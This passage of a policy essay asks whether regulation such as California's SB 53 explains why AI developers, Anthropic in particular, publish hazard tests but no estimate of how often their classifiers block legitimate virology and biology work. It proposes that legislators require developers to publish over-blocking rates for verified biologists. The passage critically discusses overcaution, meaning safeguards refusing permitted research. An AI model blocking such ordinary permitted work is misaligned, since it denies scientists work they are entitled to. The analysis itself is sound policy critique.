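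### Whether regulation explains the imbalance

Developers can reasonably answer a charge of bias by saying that governments asked for all these hazard tests. Anthropic says its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers biological weapons and several other dangers, is how it complies with SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models. Anthropic also links its risk assessments to promises companies made at an international summit in Seoul. No law or summit seems to have asked for an estimate of delayed vaccines. A company that did only what governments asked would therefore publish many hazard tests and nothing about lost research, even if its managers cared equally about both.

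That explains much of what the companies publish today, but not how the practice began. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023 and its compliance framework only in December 2025. It describes the scaling policy as voluntary and says it sometimes goes beyond what regulators require. Anthropic was therefore looking for catastrophic dangers before it needed a framework to comply with SB 53, though public pressure may have influenced it even then.

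Anthropic also measures some things that no regulator requires. It has published six editions of an economic index, which uses millions of anonymised conversations to track how people use AI at work, so it could probably also estimate how often its classifiers interrupt professional biology, at least for users whose work it has verified. The absence of such an estimate doesn't show that Anthropic is biased against science, because counting interruptions is much easier than valuing the research they delay. But regulation doesn't prevent the company from publishing the count.

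Even if regulation fully explained the imbalance, developers would still have to guess how much blocking virology requests hinders research. Legislators could improve that guess at little expense by requiring developers that publish hazard tests to also publish the share of verified biologists' requests that their public safeguards would block, and the share of those blocked requests that independent experts consider safe to answer.
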